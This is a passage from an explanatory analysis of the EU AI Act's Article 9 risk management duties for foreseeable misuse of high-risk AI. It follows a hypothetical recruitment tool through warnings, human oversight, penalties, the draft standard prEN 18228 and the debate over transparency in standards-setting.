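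The broader reading is better, and a provider would take a risk by basing its compliance on the narrow one. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that more guidelines would follow on the obligations for high-risk systems. The Commission may adopt its own view in those guidelines, but they would not bind the courts either.

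### Can the provider avoid retraining the model?

Under recital 65, a provider usually does not have to train the AI model on more data to address foreseeable misuse. This relief does not cover training the people who use the model, which Article 9(5) can require.

The provider can still change almost everything around the model. It can alter the interface, check what users enter, restrict access by other software, limit what the system shows, keep logs and hold back certain outputs. None of the measures in the table involves retraining, which probably would not stop a manager from using the tool for redundancies.

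The relief matters more if the misuse involves giving the system unsuitable material. Suppose the provider trained the warehouse tool on German CVs and the instructions exclude other languages, but recruiters submit Polish ones. The obvious fix would be to train the model on Polish CVs. Under the recital, the provider could instead make the tool detect the language and decline to rank the CV, as long as the recruiter still sees the application.

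The recital still encourages retraining in some cases, so a provider that decides against it should record why. If the model ranks parents too low even when recruiters follow the instructions, the relief doesn't apply and the provider may have to retrain the model.

### How much discretion does the provider have?

The main criticism of Article 9 is that the provider itself chooses the risk scale, estimates the figures and decides what level of risk is acceptable. Providers of recruitment tools also assess their own conformity with the Act, so nobody outside the company has to look at the risk file before the product goes on sale.

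Small choices can change the result. With a limit of 6 instead of 4, the provider of the warehouse tool could have skipped the controls on automatic rejection. It could also get a lower score by measuring probability by vacancies instead of applicants. Suppose the 15% of vacancies in the table attract half of all applications, because large employers receive the most CVs and have the least time to read them. Measured by applicants, the probability is 50%, and the score after the design changes is back at 9. AESIA calls risk assessment "a qualitative and subjective exercise".

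One reply is that a rigid rule would be worse. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called the draft's requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable. Legislators later dropped that phrase from Article 9. An insulin pump and a CV-ranking tool need different risk limits, so a single number in the Act could not suit both.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued for reasonableness and for weighing costs against benefits, combined with guidance from regulators and the involvement of the people affected. The final Act has the flexibility they wanted but little of the guidance or involvement. It doesn't define "acceptable", and recital 65 calls for experts and outside stakeholders only "when relevant".

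Weighing costs and benefits is also harder here than in a factory. Under the usual economic approach, the provider keeps adding measures until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. The provider knows what an engineer's time costs but has no obvious way to price an unfair rejection. Applicants can lose a job because someone else saved money by skipping a safeguard, so there is good reason to ask them and trade unions before setting the limit.

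Lawyers also disagree about whether a very useful system should be allowed to carry more risk. Under the EU's medical device rules, manufacturers weigh a device's risks against its benefits to patients. Article 9 doesn't mention benefits, so the provider of a hiring tool can't be sure that filling vacancies faster would justify more risk.

The other reply is that the provider has to explain its choices. Article 9 requires it to document the process, and under recital 65 it should explain why it chose its measures, so a regulator can later ask why the limit was 6 or why it counted vacancies and not people. Good records also protect careful providers, because almost any misuse looks obvious after a scandal, and a dated estimate shows what the provider could reasonably have known at the time. The draft European standard adds a procedure for setting the criteria in advance, but the provider still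 chooses them.

### Warnings and human oversight

The instructions for use must cover foreseeable misuse whichever reading of step (d) is right. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, point (3)(b)(iii) requires them to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to the risks "referred to in Article 9(2)". That reference covers all four steps, so the provider has to tell the deployer what it learns about misuse in step (b).

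For the warehouse tool, the instructions should state that a low rank is no reason to reject an applicant without reading their application. They should also state that nobody has tested the tool for choosing whom to make redundant, and that its ranking doesn't measure how well someone does their current job. The instructions must be concise as well as complete, so they shouldn't include forty pages of remote possibilities.

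Deployers need a way to notice misuse too. Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance* reports that the Spanish agency recommends combining warnings about foreseeable misuse with metrics that help users detect failures in real time. The warehouse tool could show each employer the share of its rejected applications that nobody had opened.

A warning has legal weight because Article 26 requires deployers to use the system in line with its instructions. An employer who ignores the warning breaches that duty. But this does little to help the applicant, and the provider must still adopt the design measures and controls that come before information in Article 9(5).

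Warnings also tend to be weak, because recruiters in a hurry don't reread the manual and a manager who borrows a colleague's login may never have seen it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the provider changed only the manual. Automatic rejection might fall from 40% to 36% of vacancies, and redundancy selection from 8% to 6% of employers, but the scores would stay at 9 and 8.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page also requires human oversight, which must aim to prevent or minimise the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too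 much on a machine's recommendations. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) found that Article 14 has the highest concentration of requirements about risks in human-AI interaction.

With automatic rejection, an instruction to "ensure human review" achieves little, because the recruiter who is supposed to do the review is the one who skips it. The held email works better because it is built into the tool and brings in someone else.

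Even if a provider relied on the gap in step (d) to do nothing about misuse, Article 14 would still require oversight measures, such as the alert to HR when current staff appear as applicants. But blocking staff lists altogether is more a design restriction than oversight, so the reading of step (d) still matters for redundancy selection.

### Penalties

Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, which include Articles 9, 13 and 14. Under Article 99, a provider that breaches Article 16 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Deployers that breach Article 26 face the same maximum, so the employer who uses the warehouse tool for redundancies could also be fined.

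The compliance company Lawwwing explains that the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts, and that this has also applied to small mid-caps since the 2026 amendments. If the warehouse tool's provider is a small firm with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine is €1.2 million.

These are maximum amounts, and the provider of the warehouse tool can't be fined under these rules for anything it does before 2 December 2027. After that, regulators will find it easiest to act against a provider that never evaluated misuse, because step (b) expressly requires that evaluation. A provider that evaluated misuse but took no action could still defend itself with the literal wording of step (d).

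## How do the European standards turn the duty into a procedure?

Article 9 leaves the provider to work out how to find misuses, how to score them and when to stop reducing the risk. Harmonised standards should supply much of the missing method. These are European standards that recognised bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a system that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers can use another method, but they have to show that it is good enough.

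### What the Commission asked for

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to the European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Commission wanted standards that would help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Standards bodies have long experience with health and safety.

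An amended request, M/613, followed in 2025. In February 2026, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that the request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, but did not mention Article 9. The omission is probably a mistake, since the Commission lists the risk management standard in the same reply as one of the main standards that answer the request. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months, including how they have involved smaller companies and civil society.

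JTC 21 could have started from ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, or ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. Both help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the AI Act is about harm to other people. If a manager uses the warehouse tool to choose which workers to dismiss, the provider may lose nothing, because the customer keeps paying and the dismissed workers are not the provider's customers. A provider assessing only risks to itself could honestly rate this one as low.

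CEN-CENELEC therefore based the new draft, prEN 18228, on product safety, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". The Commission had ruled ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, unsuitable for the quality management duty in Article 17 for a similar reason. It found "foundational differences" in how that standard and the Act understand risk.

### What prEN 18228 contains

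The free sample of prEN 18228 stops partway through the definitions in clause 3. It gives only the titles of clauses 4 to 12, which contain the requirements, and of Annexes A to E. The titles show the order of the steps but not how demanding each one is.

Foreseeable misuse has its own clause, 6.2.2, under risk identification. It comes after the intended purpose (6.2.1) and before the system's risk-related characteristics (6.2.3) and the hazards (6.2.4). A provider that worked in this order would list misuses before looking for hazards, much as a machine manufacturer does. In Article 9(2), by contrast, misuse first appears in step (b), after the provider has identified the risks of intended use.

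The draft then follows a chain from hazard to harm. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a companion draft on logging, repeats the definitions of three links in this chain. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Harm is injury or damage to health, or "interference with fundamental rights". An annex title places a fourth link, the "risk scenario", between the hazard and the hazardous situation. The term seems to mean the course of events that connects the two.

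Applied to the two misuses of the warehouse tool, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Automatic rejection | Redundancy selection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool ranks some good applicants too low | The ranking doesn't measure how well people do their current jobs |
| Risk scenario | A recruiter rejects everyone below a cut-off unread | A manager invents a vacancy and enters existing staff |
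| Hazardous situation | An applicant's chances depend on the ranking alone | An employee's job depends on the ranking |
| Harm | Unfair rejection | Unfair dismissal |

Listing each link separately helps the provider choose measures, because a measure can break the chain at any link. Better training data might fix the hazard in the first column. Requiring recruiters to open each application addresses the scenario but not the hazard.

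The definition of harm also covers applicants who never learn about the cut-off. Under a note to the definition, interference with a fundamental right counts as harm "irrespective of the rightsholder's awareness", so a provider can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that nobody suffered harm.

The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Its section titles place the policy for setting those criteria under management's responsibilities (4.2.2) and list separate processes for individual residual risks and overall residual risk (4.4.2 and 4.4.3). The provider would still decide whether the warehouse tool's limit should be 4 or 6, but would need a written basis for the decision.

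The state of the art partly constrains that decision, because providers must take it into account. The draft defines it as what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. If most recruitment tools held back hasty rejections for a second look, a provider whose tool didn't would struggle to call the extra risk acceptable. The comparison helps little if safeguards are weak across the industry.

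Annex C covers fundamental rights, including how protection varies between them and how to set criteria for when interference with them is acceptable. Annex D covers the evidence behind the criteria. Both annexes are "informative", meaning they are guidance, so a provider would not have to follow the part that matters most for a hiring tool, even to comply with the standard in full.

The draft seems stricter on misuse than the literal wording of the Act. Its introduction calls for acceptability criteria "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as for the intended purpose, although the negotiators had removed misuse from the Act's residual risk test. Under the draft, the provider then controls the risks it has evaluated, with no exception for misuse. A provider that followed this process would have to act on the redundancy risk, even if step (d) of Article 9(2) covers only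 intended use.

That doesn't settle the argument over step (d). A standard can't add a duty to the Act, and a provider could reject the standard and defend the literal reading. The Commission could also object to the draft. Under its checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and should leave no room for arbitrary choices. The second criterion is hard to reconcile with a provider choosing its own risk limit.

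Clause 9 sets out a "hierarchy of risk control". It presumably follows the order in Article 9(5), but the sample includes only the title. Other titles cover checking that the measures work (9.2), evaluating the remaining risk (9.3) and collecting information before and after sale (clause 12).

For transparency and human oversight, prEN 18228 refers providers to prEN 18229-1, which it calls "Logging, transparency and human oversight". But the version of prEN 18229-1 released for comment in May 2026 is titled only "Logging". It has a short clause on instructions for use and none on human oversight. A provider looking for guidance on how to design the warehouse tool's held rejection email would find none there, so JTC 21 will have to correct the reference or cover oversight in another document.

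The logging draft does help with detecting misuse. CEN says in a note that logs should let a provider or an authority verify that the system stayed "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". The logging requirements also depend on the hazardous situations the provider has found. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. For example, an employee may discover only months after losing her job that a hiring tool ranked her, and she could hardly prove it without the log for the invented vacancy.

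### Where the draft stands in December 2026

The drafts are well behind schedule. CEN's catalogue gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for the logging draft's enquiry, when national standards bodies and the public comment on the text. The enquiry began more than 15 months later, on 28 May 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to exceptional measures for the AI standards, aiming to have them available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that if the enquiry result is positive, a standard can skip the formal vote of the national members that normally follows, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version.

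Skipping the vote saves months but weakens the enquiry. Suppose a trade union shows that the clause on misuse would let providers ignore redundancy selection. Without the vote, JTC 21 could agree with the union and still publish the clause unchanged. The Commission could then cite that first version, and providers would rely on it until the next one replaced it.

DIN, the German standards body, held its public enquiry on prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The standards were due by the end of that year, about seven weeks after the enquiry closed. The draft on logging went to enquiry in the same month, and a standards catalogue lists a projected publication date of 30 May 2027 for it. The Commission must assess each standard before publishing its reference, and until then following prEN 18228 gives no presumption of conformity.

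EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, is well ahead of prEN 18228. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its enquiry in autumn 2025, and the Commission announced the publication of its Official Journal reference on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. If prEN 18228 also took about a year from that stage, its reference would appear around mid-2027.

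EN 18286 can't fill the gap in the meantime. Article 17 makes the risk management system one part of a provider's quality management, so the warehouse tool's provider could use EN 18286 to show that it has procedures, responsibilities and records. The presumption of conformity would not cover whether the provider looked for the right misuses or did enough about them, which Article 9 governs.

### Late standards and new dates

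The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. In the 2026 amending regulation, the European Union moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing the delayed standards and member states' slow progress in setting up the authorities that would apply the rules.

The new dates stay the same even if the standards are delayed again, although under Recital 40 the Commission should have supporting measures ready in time. If the reference to prEN 18228 appeared in mid-2027, the warehouse tool's provider would have about six months to rework its risk file, and less if it also had to change the product.

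Some systems will be exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), as recital 39 explains it, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives the provider of an older hiring tool a perverse incentive to keep the bulk-reject button, because removing it might count as a significant change and subject the tool to Article 9 and the other new requirements.

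The amending regulation moved the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so Article 9 no longer applies directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, so prEN 18228, whose method came from machinery, could still govern how they handle misuse.

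For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Any limit must leave the Act's overall level of protection intact.

If the Commission limited Article 9, a maker of AI for insulin pumps might handle foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971 alone. That could work for an overdose, but it would be harder to justify for a pump that works less well for one ethnic group, because the standard's definition of harm doesn't mention rights.

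The amending regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product laws. These would build on the harmonised AI standards that JTC 21 is writing, so they can't be finished until those are.

### Are private bodies deciding questions of rights?

How many unfair rejections are acceptable is a political question as much as a technical one. Galvagna (2023) warned in *Inclusive AI governance*, an Ada Lovelace Institute paper, that standards bodies seemed to lack the "expertise and legitimacy" for decisions about fundamental rights. In prEN 18228, JTC 21 lets each provider set the acceptable level, which avoids imposing the committee's own view but gives the choice to a company with a financial interest in it.

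Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, objects to the committee's membership. It counted 143 members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission instead cites a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

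The two counts may not cover the same people, since the questionnaire was about JTC 21's working groups. Outsiders can't check this, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official statistics, and told the Ombudsman that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The group argues that harmonised standards have counted as part of EU law since the Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in James Elliott Construction. It also cites a 2024 judgment, Public.Resource.Org, to argue that openness and transparency must apply to these standards.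 It concludes that the public should be able to see who is writing them.

The European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations, and that it was not responsible for what they produce or how. The Ombudsman found the second statement difficult to reconcile with the case law. In the 2016 judgment, the Court had ruled that the Commission must subject the organisations' work to "detailed monitoring".

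By February 2026 the Commission had accepted that responsibility but left the technical content to the standards bodies. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it and reconsider writing its own "common specifications" under Article 41.

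However, it rejected most of the complainant's demands. It argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would shut out AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs, and that anyone can comment during the enquiry.

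CEN and CENELEC's internal rules keep working documents inside the organisations, but in an annex to that reply they said they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The Commission added that industry doesn't hold every important post. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, convenes the working group that hosts prEN 18228, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group.

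The argument about expertise is good, because writing a workable test for hiring software takes people who have built some. It supports involving industry but not hiding which company each expert works for. The appeal to the enquiry became weaker in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC decided that comments on some drafts could wait for the next version.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The case record attached to the European Commission's reply (2026) shows that she closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary, she accepted that the Commission meaningfully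 reviews standards before approving them.

The European Ombudsman still asked the Commission for more openness, and announced the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her finding of no maladministration gives the Commission little legal reason to act quickly.

The Commission could respond in the wider reform of standardisation that it proposed in October 2026. The new regulation would repeal the 2012 regulation that governs the system, as Adach (2026) reported for OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) described the reform's aims as faster standards and more representation for smaller companies. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the new regulation, so it will probably come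 too late to affect the first version of prEN 18228.
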